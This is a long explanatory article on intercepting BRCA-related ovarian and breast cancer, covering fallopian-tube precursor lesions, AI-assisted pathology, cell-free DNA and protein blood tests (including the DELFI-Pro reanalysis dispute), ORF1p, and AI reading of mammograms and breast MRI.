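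The researchers cut very thin slices from each specimen. They treated one slice with fluorescent antibodies that attach to particular proteins, photographed it, bleached away the color and repeated the process with new antibodies. After 13 rounds, they had mapped 31 antibody markers cell by cell. On a neighboring slice, they measured the activity of nearly all genes in each small region they selected. Only 35 specimens had enough material for this second step.

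They found that the immune response begins very early and then weakens. Even in p53 signatures, some cells had switched on genes that respond to interferon, an alarm signal best known for its role against viruses. Damaged DNA may set off the alarm. In STICs, the team saw chromosome fragments in small sacs outside the nucleus. Some sacs had burst, and a protein that detects stray DNA had gathered there.

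Immune cells followed a similar course. One type of dendritic cell, which shows fragments of abnormal proteins to killer T cells, was 12 times as common in the tissue around STICs without cancer as in normal tissue. Around STICs that accompanied cancer, it was only a twelfth as common as around those without. Killer T cells also increased and then declined, and more of those that remained showed signs of exhaustion. Cells that suppress immune responses became more common. The researchers interpret this as the immune system holding abnormal cells in check at first and later losing the ability to do so. If they are right, a treatment that strengthens immunity would be most likely to work before or during the early STIC stage.

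| Lesion | People | Inherited BRCA mutation | Lining cells with interferon markers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p53 signature, no cancer | 10 | 10 | 22% |
| STIC, no cancer | 9 | 5 | 33% |
| STIC with cancer | 24 | 7 | 43% |
| Invasive cancer | the same 24 | 7 | 26% |

The groups differ in mutation status and age as well as stage of disease. All ten people with p53 signatures were carriers, compared with 7 of the 24 who had cancer. The median age was 47 in the groups without cancer and 65.5 in the group with it. Kader and colleagues found that interferon activity rose whether or not the patient had a BRCA mutation, so the mutation is a less likely explanation for the rise. Age is harder to rule out, because the immune system changes with age. The group that had STIC without cancer included only nine people, so one or two unusual lesions could shift its results considerably.

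### AI that helps pathologists find STIC

Studies like this one depend on a pathologist noticing a lesion, which is difficult when most specimens contain none. A team at Radboud University Medical Center, including Basser grantee Michiel Simons, trained a deep learning model to help.

The model analyzes a scanned slide of tubal tissue stained with the pink and purple dyes that pathologists ordinarily use. It estimates how likely each area is to contain a STIC or a STIL and draws a box around any area that scores above a set threshold. The team trained it on 118 cases with a lesion and 51 without. On two separate sets of slides, it reached AUCs of 0.98 and 0.95.

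Bogaerts and colleagues then tested whether the model improved the work of 26 pathologists and trainees from 11 countries. Each examined the same 100 slides twice, once with the model's boxes and once without, at least four weeks apart. Thirty of the slides contained a STIC or a STIL.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 93% |
| Specificity | 92% | 97% |
| Agreement between readers (kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

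With the model, readers also spent 44 seconds less on each slide, or about a third less time. Sensitivity improved for 22 of the 26 readers and stayed the same for the other four. This is good evidence that the model helps under test conditions, but the slides came from a collection the team had already used to validate it, and 30% of them contained a lesion, far more than a pathologist would normally see. If 3% of 1,000 slides had a lesion, the same error rates would give about 28 correct findings and 29 false alarms with the model, compared with 25 and 78 without it. Pathologists can check a suspicious area with extra stains, so a false alarm at this stage takes time and money but doesn't lead directly to treatment.

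The model did less well on new material. In the 2026 study, Bouwmeester and colleagues returned to stored tissue from 19 carriers and cut a new slice every 0.15 millimeters, producing 1,437 extra slides. Of the 84 that contained a STIC or a STIL, the model flagged 58 and the human review flagged 79. The researchers had not designed the study to measure the model's accuracy, and the trainee who searched the slides knew which patients had later developed cancer. Still, the model found fewer lesions than the researchers had expected, and they think it probably did not adapt well to slides unlike those it was trained on. It did find one STIC that pathologists had earlier overlooked on an original slide.

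The study's main result is that extra slices of the tubes revealed lesions that no reader could have found before, because they were not on the original slides. Five of the women had apparently healthy tubes at surgery but later developed cancer in the lining of the abdomen. The extra slices revealed a STIC or an invasive cancer in all five, and nothing in five women who had stayed free of cancer for ten years.

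Pathologists normally cut the tube into pieces 2–3 millimeters thick and examine a slice from each, while the median STIC is 1.5 millimeters across. A lesion of that size would therefore fall between the cuts a quarter to half of the time. Better AI can't find these missed lesions unless laboratories also cut more slices. Extra slices for everyone would be expensive, since the great majority of women have nothing to find, but AI could make reading them cheaper. The benefit may also be smaller than these five cases suggest. The original reports generally did not state whether pathologists had followed the recommended protocol for examining the tubes, and an earlier study that made two extra cuts found additional STIC in only 4 of 56 cases.

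### Working out the order of events

Researchers can't tell from any of this work what a lesion would have become if a surgeon hadn't removed it. They see each lesion at a single moment, so they have to infer how lesions develop by comparing ones at different stages from different people.

To follow gene activity from normal tissue to cancer, Kader and colleagues used a statistical model that assumed the stages occur in a fixed order and that activity moves in one direction across them. That is a reasonable way to get more from a small sample, but the results can't be evidence for the order itself. For some lesions, the order may be reversed. *Ovarian Cancers*, a review of the genetics of these diseases, notes that in some patients without an inherited mutation, the STIC was a metastasis to the tube from a cancer elsewhere.

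Another method uses a computer to propose the order by arranging tissue samples according to how similar their gene activity is, with normal tissue at one end and cancer at the other. Each sample's position is its "pseudotime". *Reconstruction of epithelial transcriptional trajectories reveals heterogeneous progression and early therapy-resistance programs* applied this method to public data on tubal tissue. STICs from women without cancer ranged from early to fairly late positions, while those that accompanied cancer were further along. *Integrated Spatial Analysis of Ovarian Precancerous Lesions* also concluded that the name STIC covers several biologically different lesions. These differences could eventually help doctors tell which lesions are dangerous. But pseudotime measures only resemblance, so a lesion that looks halfway to cancer might never have progressed further.

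The Columbia University project led by Elham Azizi, with José McFaline-Figueroa's laboratory, is a more ambitious attempt at the same problem. According to Hadley, the team will combine single-cell, spatial and imaging data from the Gray atlas and train AI models to recognize different states of breast and gynecologic tissue, from normal to precancerous. The models should also show which interactions between abnormal cells and immune cells mark each state. The researchers will then try to infer which genes switch others on or off, mapping these links as gene regulatory networks, and reconstruct how one state leads to the next.

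In principle, such a network could point to a gene that a drug might block. But the activity of two genes can rise and fall together because one controls the other, or because both respond to something else. Data from a single moment often cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers will need to test any promising link in the laboratory by altering one gene and watching the other. Columbia announced the project in July 2026 and has not yet reported results.

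At the University of Pittsburgh, Rinda Soong and Shikhar Uttam plan to reconstruct precursor lesions in the fallopian tubes in three dimensions. A flat slice can make one branching lesion look like several separate ones, or miss the spot where it has begun to invade. The team will combine data on the cells' shape, surroundings and gene activity, and examine changes in the nucleus at a scale of billionths of a meter. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine refers to "innovative computational methods" but does not say whether they include AI.

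Sydney Shaffer of Penn has a current Basser grant for "lineage tracing" in carriers' breast tissue, or working out which cells descend from which, for example from the mutations they share. Researchers can use the resulting family tree to establish that one change came before another, but not to determine what a lesion would have done next.

The most direct evidence about whether a lesion will lead to cancer comes from following women after surgery. Bouwmeester and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 27.5% of carriers with a STIC later developed cancer in the lining of the abdomen, compared with 0.9% of those without one. These cancers presumably came from cells that had left the tubes before surgery, so the figures don't measure how often a STIC left in place would turn into cancer. Among the 19 women whose tissue the team re-examined, those who later became ill tended to have STICs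 with more separate patches, but the group was too small to support a prediction. The researchers want hospitals in many countries to register every patient with a STIC so that they can eventually compare enough lesions with patients' outcomes.

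## Blood tests read by machine learning

A blood test would be the easiest way to look for a STIC while it is still in the body. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood, and tumors also release proteins. Several research groups are training statistical models to recognize cancer from these traces.

The test with the closest ties to the Basser Center is DELFI-Pro, for ovarian cancer. A team led from Johns Hopkins University developed it with Susan Domchek and Ronny Drapkin of Penn, and the Gray Foundation paid for part of the work. *Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer Using Cell-Free DNA Fragmentomes and Protein Biomarkers* (Medina, Annapragada and colleagues, 2024) reported that it detected more than twice as many of the earliest cancers as the standard blood marker. A later reanalysis of the same data suggests that most, and perhaps all, of the test's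 accuracy comes from two proteins doctors can already measure.

### CA-125 and HE4

The standard marker is CA-125, the protein that doctors once used to screen carriers. It is part of a larger protein called MUC16, and cancer can raise it, but so can harmless growths and inflammation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative discrimination of malignant and benign ovarian masses using cfDNA fragmentomics*, measured CA-125 in women with an ovarian mass at two Chinese hospitals. It was below the usual limit of 35 units per milliliter in 14% of those with cancer, and at or above that limit in 32% of those with a benign mass.

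In the same women, HE4 (human epididymis protein 4) was high in only 11% of those with a benign mass, but it missed 32% of the cancers. HE4 also rises with age. Because the two proteins tend to give wrong results in different women, combining them usually works better than using either one alone. Since 2009, doctors have had a formula that combines them, the Risk of Ovarian Malignancy Algorithm (ROMA), which also takes account of menopause. It is meant for assessing a mass that doctors have already found.

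### From a blood sample to a score

DELFI stands for "DNA evaluation of fragments for early interception". According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI 'Liquid Biopsies' Using Cell-Free DNA, Protein Biomarkers, Could Aid Early Detection* (2024), it works because healthy cells package their DNA neatly and cancer cells do not. When a healthy cell dies, its DNA breaks at fairly regular points, while a dying cancer cell leaves a more irregular mixture of fragments.

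The laboratory spins the blood to remove the cells and extracts the cell-free DNA from a few milliliters of the remaining plasma. It then sequences this DNA at about twofold coverage, reading each part of the genome about twice on average. This coverage is too shallow to find individual mutations reliably, but it is cheap and shows where in the genome each fragment came from and how long it was.

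Software divides most of the genome into 473 regions of 5 million DNA letters each and calculates the ratio of short fragments, under 150 letters, to longer ones in each region. A model trained on a few hundred women could easily find false patterns in 473 ratios, so the researchers condense the ratios into fewer numbers, called principal components. Each component describes a way the ratios in many regions vary together.

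The software also counts the fragments from each chromosome arm, because ovarian cancers often gain or lose whole arms. It expresses each count as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the normal average. Finally, the laboratory measures CA-125 and HE4, usually in the same blood sample.

A method called logistic regression combines all these measurements into one score between 0 and 1:

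score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

t = b₀ + b₁·CA-125 + b₂·HE4 + Σ cⱼ·Fⱼ + Σ dₖ·Zₖ

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the principal components of the fragment lengths, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the z-scores of the chromosome arms. Σ means the model adds up all the terms of that kind. The constant b₀ sets the starting point, and the other b, c and d terms are weights. A positive weight means that a higher measurement raises the score. The total, t, can be any number, and the first line converts it to the 0–1 scale. A t of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a t of 3 gives 0.95.

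Training finds the weights that best separate women known to have cancer from women without it. The procedure penalizes large weights, so measurements that add little end up with a weight of zero. The test, which Johns Hopkins describes as AI, uses one of the simpler kinds of machine learning, and anyone can inspect the weights. In the final model, the two proteins account for 69% of the total weight, the chromosome arms for 24%, and the fragment lengths that gave the test its name for only 7%.

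A score above 0.66 counts as positive. The researchers chose that cutoff because every healthy woman in the group they used to build the model scored below it.

### Results in 591 women

That group, the discovery group, had 479 women from the Netherlands and Denmark. Of these, 94 had ovarian cancer, 203 had a benign mass and 182 had no known ovarian growth. A separate validation group in the United States had 40 women with cancer, 50 with a benign mass and 22 with no growth. The main version of the test compares women with cancer to women with no growth.

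In the discovery group, the researchers used cross-validation. They trained the model on four-fifths of the women, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every woman had a score from a model trained without her. They repeated this process ten times and averaged the results. For the validation group, they used one fixed model and the same cutoff.

| Stage | Cancers, discovery | DELFI-Pro | CA-125 alone | Cancers, validation | DELFI-Pro | CA-125 alone |
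|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 32 | 72% | 34% | 14 | 71% | 57% |
| II | 26 | 69% | 62% | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| III | 30 | 87% | 63% | 11 | 73% | 64% |
| IV | 2 | 100% | 100% | 6 | 83% | 67% |
| All, including unknown stage | 94 | 77% | 53% | 40 | 73% | 60% |

The percentages are sensitivities at cutoffs that gave a specificity above 99% in the discovery group. The AUC was 0.96 in the discovery group and 0.93 in the validation group.

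Most of DELFI-Pro's advantage over CA-125 comes from stage I cancers in the discovery group, where it detected 23 of 32 and CA-125 detected 11. In stage II the difference was two women. In the validation group, DELFI-Pro detected 10 of 14 stage I cancers and CA-125 detected 8. None of the 22 healthy women in that group tested positive, but with so few women, this result is compatible with a true specificity as low as 89%.

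The test did best on high-grade serous carcinoma, the usual type in carriers. It detected 90% of the 39 cases in the discovery group and 81% of the 16 in the validation group. But the study included only five known carriers, four with cancer and one with a benign mass. Medina and colleagues did not have the BRCA status of any of the 204 women without a growth, so they could not estimate how often the test would give a false positive in a healthy carrier.

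Scores were about the same in cancer patients with and without symptoms, which is encouraging for a screening test. But the researchers took the blood at diagnosis, so the samples can't show whether the test would have been positive a year or two earlier, when a warning would have been more useful.

The team trained a second version to distinguish cancers from benign masses, a harder task. Its AUC was 0.88 in the discovery group and 0.81 in the validation group.

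### The same data without the DNA

The Johns Hopkins team published its data and code, which allowed outsiders to check how much the DNA contributed. Wood, Roy and Ballew (2025), in *Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection*, fitted a logistic regression to the two proteins alone:

t = −2.22 + 1.25·C + 1.02·H

C and H are the levels of CA-125 and HE4 on a logarithmic scale, adjusted so that about 95% of healthy people fall between −2 and 2. A woman in the middle of the healthy range for both proteins scores 0.10, and one at the top of the range for both scores 0.90. These scores are not a woman's chance of having cancer, because the model treats the two groups as equally common and ovarian cancer is rare.

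| Model | AUC, discovery | AUC, validation | Sensitivity, discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELFI-Pro as published | 0.96 | 0.93 | 80% |
| DELFI-Pro retrained without 42 suspect samples | 0.94 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Two proteins, Johns Hopkins model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Two proteins, Wood and colleagues' model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 70% |

The sensitivities in this table differ slightly from those in the original paper because Wood and colleagues set the cutoffs differently. They allowed one false positive among the 182 healthy women, for a specificity of 99.5%, while the original team allowed none. One healthy woman had an unusually high CA-125 level, so avoiding any false positives requires a cutoff of 128.5 units per milliliter. Accepting her as the one false positive lowers the cutoff to 52.2 and raises the sensitivity of CA-125 alone from 53% to 69%. DELFI-Pro gains only three percentage points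 from the same change, so its published lead over CA-125 shrinks by about half.

### How technical variation can mislead a model

The reanalysis also found a problem in the DNA measurements. Laboratories process samples in batches, and small differences in chemicals, machines or handling can shift the results of a whole batch. These shifts do little harm if every batch has a similar mix of sick and healthy people. In the DELFI-Pro data, 42 of the 94 cancer samples in the discovery group came from 16 early batches that contained none of the study's healthy women. Several of the chromosome measurements in those samples differed markedly from the rest.

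If the preparation of the early batches made one arm of chromosome 11 look scarce, the main model would learn that a low reading on that arm means cancer, because its only samples from those batches came from cancer patients. Cross-validation would not expose the mistake, because the women held back for testing would include others from the same batches, with the same false signal. Accuracy would drop only in a new group of patients without the low reading.

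Wood and colleagues tested for this by looking at the cancer patients alone. If the chromosome measurements reflected only the disease, they should not have distinguished early batches from later ones. But 17 of the 39 measurements distinguished them with an AUC above 0.75, and three exceeded 0.9. Within the later batches, none of the 39 separated cancer patients from healthy women that well. A chart in the original paper had seemed to show certain chromosome losses in nearly all the cancers. Wood and colleagues traced that pattern to the batch problem and a plotting error that had rearranged the chart's labels without moving the data.

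When Wood and colleagues removed the 42 samples and retrained DELFI-Pro, the weights changed considerably. One arm of chromosome 18, previously the second most important, dropped out of the model, and an arm of chromosome 10 that had no weight before became the most important. This suggests that the model had not learned a stable biological pattern, although removing the samples also cut the number of cancers in the training set from 94 to 52, which could have changed the weights on its own.

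### The developers' reply

Five of the DELFI-Pro researchers peer-reviewed the reanalysis and answered these criticisms in signed comments, which appear in PeerJ's *Review History*. They pointed out that a supplementary figure in their own paper already included a model with only the two proteins. Wood and colleagues had overlooked it and added it to later drafts.

The developers retrained DELFI-Pro without the 42 samples and found no statistically significant change in sensitivity, specificity or AUC. They argued that the chromosome changes in their data match those known from ovarian tumors, so discarding these measurements would remove real biological information. They also objected that Wood and colleagues had designed their model after the validation results were public. Anyone who tries several models against known results is likely to find one that does well by luck.

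That last objection is fair, and Wood and colleagues accept that their model needs testing on new patients. But it applies much less to the two-protein model that the developers themselves had trained on the discovery group before this dispute. That model reached an AUC of 0.98 in the validation group, compared with 0.93 for DELFI-Pro. With only 40 cancers and 22 healthy women, the difference may be due to chance. The data therefore do not establish that the proteins work better alone, but they also show no benefit from adding the DNA.

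The retraining result doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares two versions of DELFI-Pro, and the dispute is about whether either version beats the proteins. The lack of statistical significance in such a small group is also weak evidence that the batches had no effect. A convincing test would need new samples from sick and healthy women, mixed in every batch and processed after the researchers had finalized both models. Medina and colleagues say that a larger prospective study is under way.

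Both sides have commercial ties. DELFI Diagnostics, which has licensed patents on the underlying method, gave the original study a research grant. Victor Velculescu, the study's senior author, co-founded the company, sits on its board and owns stock in it. Robert Scharpf, another founder, is its head of data science. Both signed the reply, and PeerJ notes that the reviewers had declared a potential conflict of interest. Johns Hopkins also owns part of DELFI. Domchek reported no conflicts, while Drapkin reported a Dana-Farber patent on ovarian cancer detection and fees from two drug companies. On the other side, the affiliations listed on the reanalysis include Blackjack Biotechnologies, a Baltimore company.

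### Whether DNA adds anything in other studies

*Multi-analyte approach combining cfDNA sequencing and protein testing for early ovarian cancer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of two other studies that compared the same kinds of measurement. At a specificity of 95%, CA-125 alone detected 79.0% of ovarian cancers. Adding a test for tumor DNA in blood raised this to 85.5%. Adding HE4 instead, by means of ROMA, raised it to 86.2%, and HE4 is a protein that is much cheaper to measure than tumor DNA. Combining CA-125 and tumor DNA with four other proteins gave the best result, 94.2%.

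The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is more favorable to DNA. It used fragment lengths and chromosome changes, as DELFI-Pro does, along with two other kinds of DNA pattern. A set of machine learning models reduced these to a single DNA score, and a logistic regression then combined that score with the two proteins:

t = −10.69 + 5.40·D + 0.38·log₂(CA-125) + 0.92·log₂(HE4)

D is the DNA score, from 0 to 1, and log₂ means that each doubling of a protein's level adds the same amount to t. For example, a woman with a mass might have a CA-125 of 64 and an HE4 of 128. If her DNA score is 0.2, her final score is 0.29, below the cutoff of 0.465, and the model classifies the mass as benign. If her DNA score is instead 0.5, her final score is 0.67 and the model predicts cancer.

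The researchers trained the model on 236 women and tested it on 172 later patients from the same hospital and 136 from another. The AUC was 0.964 in both test groups. Without the DNA score, it was 0.066 lower in one group and 0.046 lower in the other, differences too large to attribute to chance. Both proteins were normal in 13 of the cancers in the test groups. The DNA score alone flagged 9 of these, but at that cutoff it also wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the benign masses.

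This study was better protected against the batch problem. The training group had equal numbers of cancers and benign masses, both hospitals handled blood the same way, and laboratory staff did not know who had cancer. The DNA score remained linked to cancer after the researchers adjusted for ten measures of technical quality. Nanjing Geneseeq Technology processed the samples and employs some of the study's authors, so this study also involves a commercial interest.

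The result supports the general idea behind DELFI-Pro, but not the claim that DELFI-Pro works in screening. Benign masses often raise CA-125, so DNA can add more when the task is to tell them from cancer than when it is to screen healthy women, who seldom have high levels. When Liu and colleagues applied the DNA score to 148 women with no symptoms and no mass on ultrasound, it flagged nine, or 6%. The researchers propose the test only as an aid for women who already have a mass.

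### ORF1p, a protein that healthy tissue barely makes

Drapkin has also worked on a blood test that relies on one protein, ORF1p, instead of a model with many inputs. ORF1p comes from LINE-1, a stretch of DNA that can copy itself into new places in the genome. Every human cell contains many copies of LINE-1, most of them broken. Healthy cells keep the working copies switched off by attaching chemical tags called methyl groups to the DNA.

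Cancer cells often lose these tags. *LINE-1 ORF1p as a candidate biomarker in high grade serous ovarian carcinoma* reports that removing them from fallopian tube lining cells switched on ORF1p. The study also detected the protein in STICs discovered by chance and showed that ovarian cancer cells release it into their surroundings. Since normal tissues make almost none, ORF1p in the blood should be a more specific warning sign than CA-125, which healthy people also have.

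The amounts are so small that ordinary tests miss them. In *Ultrasensitive detection of circulating LINE-1 ORF1p as a specific multi-cancer biomarker*, Taylor, Wu and colleagues (2023) used Simoa, a technique that can detect single molecules. Magnetic beads coated with a capture reagent pick up the protein, and a second reagent that carries an enzyme then attaches to it. Some of these reagents are small antibodies from llamas, according to The ASCO Post's *Novel blood test may offer early cancer detection*. The beads settle into microscopic wells, where the enzyme makes a glowing substance. In a standard test, this substance would spread through a much larger volume and be too faint to see. In a tiny well, one enzyme molecule makes enough of it to detect, so the instrument can count the wells that glow.

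The journal version of the study reports that 25 microliters of plasma, less than a drop, is enough for the assay. Later versions can detect as little as 0.016 picograms of ORF1p per milliliter. ORF1p molecules form groups of three, and at that concentration 25 microliters would contain only about 1,600 groups.

According to the trade publication Dark Daily, the first version of the test found ORF1p in 71% of ovarian cancer patients and 58% of colorectal cancer patients, but in only 5 of 406 healthy people, for a specificity of 98.8%. *LINE-1 ORF1p expression occurs in clear cell ovarian carcinoma precursors*, which Drapkin also co-wrote, applied two newer versions to a less common type of ovarian cancer. Both gave positive results for all five patients, including two at stage I, but their specificities were lower, at 96% and 84%.

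ORF1p cannot show where a cancer is, because many types produce it, and some cancers do not release enough to measure. *Ultrasensitive blood test detects pan cancer biomarker*, from Mass General Brigham, therefore describes testing for it as an addition to other tests. Medina and colleagues, including Drapkin, cite the ORF1p work among earlier approaches with limited sensitivity for early-stage disease. The protein is an attractive target for interception because it is present in STIC tissue, but the ovarian results in blood come from women who already had cancer.

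### How small a lesion a blood test could find

Stage describes how far a cancer has spread, so a stage I ovarian cancer can be many centimeters wide. The smallest cancer of known size in Liu and colleagues' study measured 1.4 centimeters. A typical STIC is 1.5 millimeters wide, about a ninth of that, and only a few cells thick.

Most cell-free DNA comes from healthy cells, so researchers have to find a tumor's DNA amid an excess of normal DNA, according to *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules*. The chromosome changes that DELFI-Pro measures occur in early tubal lesions, but lesions this small may shed too little DNA for a blood test to detect the changes.

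A rough calculation shows how little of the DNA in a woman's plasma would come from a STIC. A typical STIC might contain 50,000 cells, while a solid tumor one centimeter across contains several hundred million, about 10,000 times as many. If such a tumor supplied 1% of the DNA in plasma, and the STIC shed DNA at the same rate per cell, about one fragment in a million would come from the STIC. Twofold sequencing reads some 40 million fragments, so about 40 would come from the lesion, scattered across the genome. Each of DELFI-Pro's 473 regions yields around 60,000 fragments, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 250 from one sample to the next. No model could detect an occasional extra fragment against that variation.

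Sequencing the sample more deeply would not solve the problem, because a blood sample contains a limited amount of DNA. DELFI-Pro uses up to 15 nanograms, or roughly 4,500 copies of the genome. At one part in a million, fewer than one sample in 200 would contain a given mutation from the STIC. Researchers could draw more blood or search for thousands of mutations at once, but they would not know in advance which mutations a new lesion had. A STIC also lies on the inner surface of the fallopian tube and has not yet grown into the tissue beneath, so much of what it sheds may never reach the blood.

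Proteins have an advantage here because one cell can release many copies. But at the lowest concentration the ORF1p test can detect, a woman's plasma would hold about 160 million of the three-molecule groups. To maintain that level, a STIC of 50,000 cells would need to keep about 3,000 groups per cell in circulation. Whether it could do so depends on how fast the cells release the protein and how fast the body clears it.

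There is little direct evidence on how tumor size affects test scores. In the version of DELFI-Pro for ovarian masses, larger lesions tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.65. The reported P value of 0.03 implies that this correlation comes from only about 11 women. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between tumor size and their combined score, but all the cancers they studied were far larger than a STIC. If blood tests can detect only tumors of a centimeter or more, they may still save lives by finding cancer early, but not early enough to intercept it.

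## Scans read by AI

Unlike a blood test, a scan can show where an abnormality is, and many carriers already have scans every year. Researchers hope AI can find warning signs in these scans that radiologists miss. The evidence is strongest for mammograms, because hospitals have kept huge numbers of them. AI for breast MRI, the more important scan for carriers, was still largely at the research stage in 2025, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

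### From a scan to a score

Researchers first label old scans according to what later happened to each patient. Biopsies usually confirm the cancers, and the comparison group is women who stayed free of cancer for at least a year.

The model is usually a neural network. A computer stores a scan as a grid of brightness values. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the scan, multiplying the values under each filter by its weights and adding up the results. Early filters respond to simple features such as edges and spots, and later ones combine these into larger patterns. The last step produces a score, p, between 0 and 1.

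During training, software calculates a penalty for each score:

penalty = −ln(p) if the woman had cancer

penalty = −ln(1 − p) if she did not

A cancer with a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, then repeats the process many times.

A large network can memorize its training scans, so researchers test it on women whose scans it has never processed. In *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used 171,168 mammograms from 9,133 women. They kept all of a woman's mammograms in the same group so that the model could not score well by recognizing her breasts. The model compares a woman's latest mammogram with up to five earlier ones. In the test group, its AUC was 0.91 for cancers diagnosed within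 a year and 0.80 for those diagnosed within ten years, compared with 0.83 and 0.65 for the radiologists' ratings. But about half of the examinations came from women who had already had breast cancer, so the model might perform differently in ordinary screening.

Someone must then choose the score above which a woman needs attention, often based on practical limits. A US hospital that serves many poorer patients used a model called Mirai to select women for faster follow-up. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* reports that the team ran Mirai on 114,229 of the hospital's past mammograms and set the threshold to flag the top 10%, based on how many women the clinic could handle.

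A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another, because machines, settings and patients differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography model in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services, the model's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read them, and its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers had to reset the threshold when they ran the model on new patients at 12 sites, because its scores had shifted.

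### Finding a cancer and predicting one

Detection models are used to find cancer that is already visible, while prediction models use a normal-looking scan to estimate a woman's chance of developing cancer later. The two tasks overlap because a scan that a radiologist called normal may contain a small tumor. To reduce the overlap, researchers can leave out scans taken shortly before diagnosis. *Deep Learning Model to Assess Cancer Risk*, an early study of MRI scans from 1,183 high-risk women, excluded scans from the six months before diagnosis when testing its model.

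There is good evidence that prediction models work partly by detecting cancers or precursor lesions that are already there. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a large comparison in which Mirai, which was built for prediction, had a five-year AUC of 0.67. Three models trained only to detect cancer did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.65. In a University of Chicago study, Mirai's accuracy depended heavily on the image of the breast that later developed cancer. Allegretto reports in *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* that the researchers concluded the model may be detecting precancerous changes.

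A 2026 study applied a prediction model to 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, of whom 817 developed breast cancer. The average risk score of the women with cancer began to rise as early as six years before diagnosis, according to Healthcare in Europe. This is an average, and one woman's score could rise for other reasons. The lead researcher, Constance Lehman, is also chief executive of Clairity, which develops such models, according to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*.

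A general risk score may add little for a carrier. Among the 2% of women scored as highest risk by BRAIx, an Australian model trained on mammograms from nearly 400,000 women, nearly one in ten developed breast cancer within four years of a clear mammogram, according to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Ahead Using Routine Mammograms*. Many carriers already face a risk not far below that. In *Validation of the BOADICEA model in a prospective cohort*, which tested a calculator of five-year risk, 209 of 2,979 carriers (7%) developed breast cancer. Carriers need information that a genetic test can't provide, such as whether and where abnormal cells have appeared.

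### Breast MRI in carriers

Few studies of AI on breast scans report results for carriers separately, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 does. The most detailed, *‘Earlier than Early’ Detection of Breast Cancer in Israeli BRCA Mutation Carriers* (Anaby, Shavin and colleagues, 2023), is from the Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It compared 53 carriers whose cancer appeared on an MRI scan, and who had also had a scan about a year earlier, with 53 carriers who had stayed free of cancer.

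A radiologist who knew where each tumor would appear reviewed the earlier scans. In 32 of the 53 women, a spot averaging 6 millimeters wide was already visible at that location. The original radiologists had reported 19 of these 32 scans as normal or harmless. The team then trained a network on small images of the suspicious spots and their surroundings, and of similar spots from the women without cancer. The network correctly classified 21 of the 32 early cancers, for a sensitivity of 66%, and 47 of the 53 harmless spots, for a specificity of 89%.

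The task would be harder in a clinic than these figures suggest. The researchers marked each spot by hand, so the network never had to search a whole breast. A real scan can contain several bright spots, and each could cause a false alarm. At the same error rate, and if errors were independent, a healthy woman with three spots would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The 21 correct classifications are also only 40% of all 53 cancers, because another 21 women had nothing visible on the earlier scan.

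With only 32 early cancers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The team trained the network on 84 scans at a time and tested it on the one left out, but did not test it at another hospital. About three-quarters of the women with cancer had a BRCA1 mutation, compared with about half of the others, so the network may have picked up differences between BRCA1 and BRCA2 carriers as well as signs of cancer.

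These tumors grow fast, which limits what AI can find on the previous year's scan. Anaby and colleagues cite a volume doubling time of 46 days for invasive breast cancers in BRCA1 carriers. At that rate, a tumor's diameter grows about sixfold in a year. In the women with no earlier abnormality, tumors averaged 7.8 millimeters at diagnosis, so a typical one growing that fast would have been just over 1 millimeter wide a year before, less than the 2-millimeter thickness of the scan slices. More frequent scans would probably help these women more than better software would.

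*Early Detection of Breast Cancer in MRI Using AI* (Hirsch et al., 2024), a larger study of high-risk women in general, used 3,029 MRI scans from 910 women. In 115 cases, doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of calling a scan negative. The model's AUC was 0.72, according to MedImaging. If a radiologist had looked again at the 10% of scans with the highest scores, they might have found up to 35 of the 115 cancers earlier, compared with about 12 in a random 10%. They would still have missed most of the cancers. The women's average age was 52, and all the scans came from one New York cancer center.

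### Why models may do worse in carriers

Carriers start screening young. In a Dutch MRI program described in *Amount of fibroglandular tissue FGT and background parenchymal enhancement BPE*, the 573 carriers had their first scan at a median age of 37, and the other women at 44. The 54,014 women in the 2026 study of risk scores over time had a median age of 61.

Younger women tend to have denser breasts, and dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumors do. According to *SEOM clinical guidelines in Hereditary Breast and ovarian cancer*, a pooled analysis of carriers found that mammography alone detected only 40% of breast cancers, while mammography and MRI together detected 93%. AI can find some tumors that radiologists miss on a mammogram, but not those the image doesn't show. RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* describes a study of women who had one breast removed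 because of cancer, many of whom had dense tissue. Of 111 new cancers in the other breast, AI detected 73 and radiologists 61, but both missed 34.

Tumors in carriers are also often of a higher grade, meaning that their cells look more abnormal, and have distinctive features on MRI, according to *Prediction of germline BRCA mutation using clinicopathologic, MRI semantic, and radiomics features*. These differences could make a model more or less accurate. Most of the cancers the Israeli network classified correctly were triple negative, while half of those it missed were hormone-responsive. A model might therefore do better in BRCA1 carriers, who more often have triple-negative tumors, than in BRCA2 carriers.

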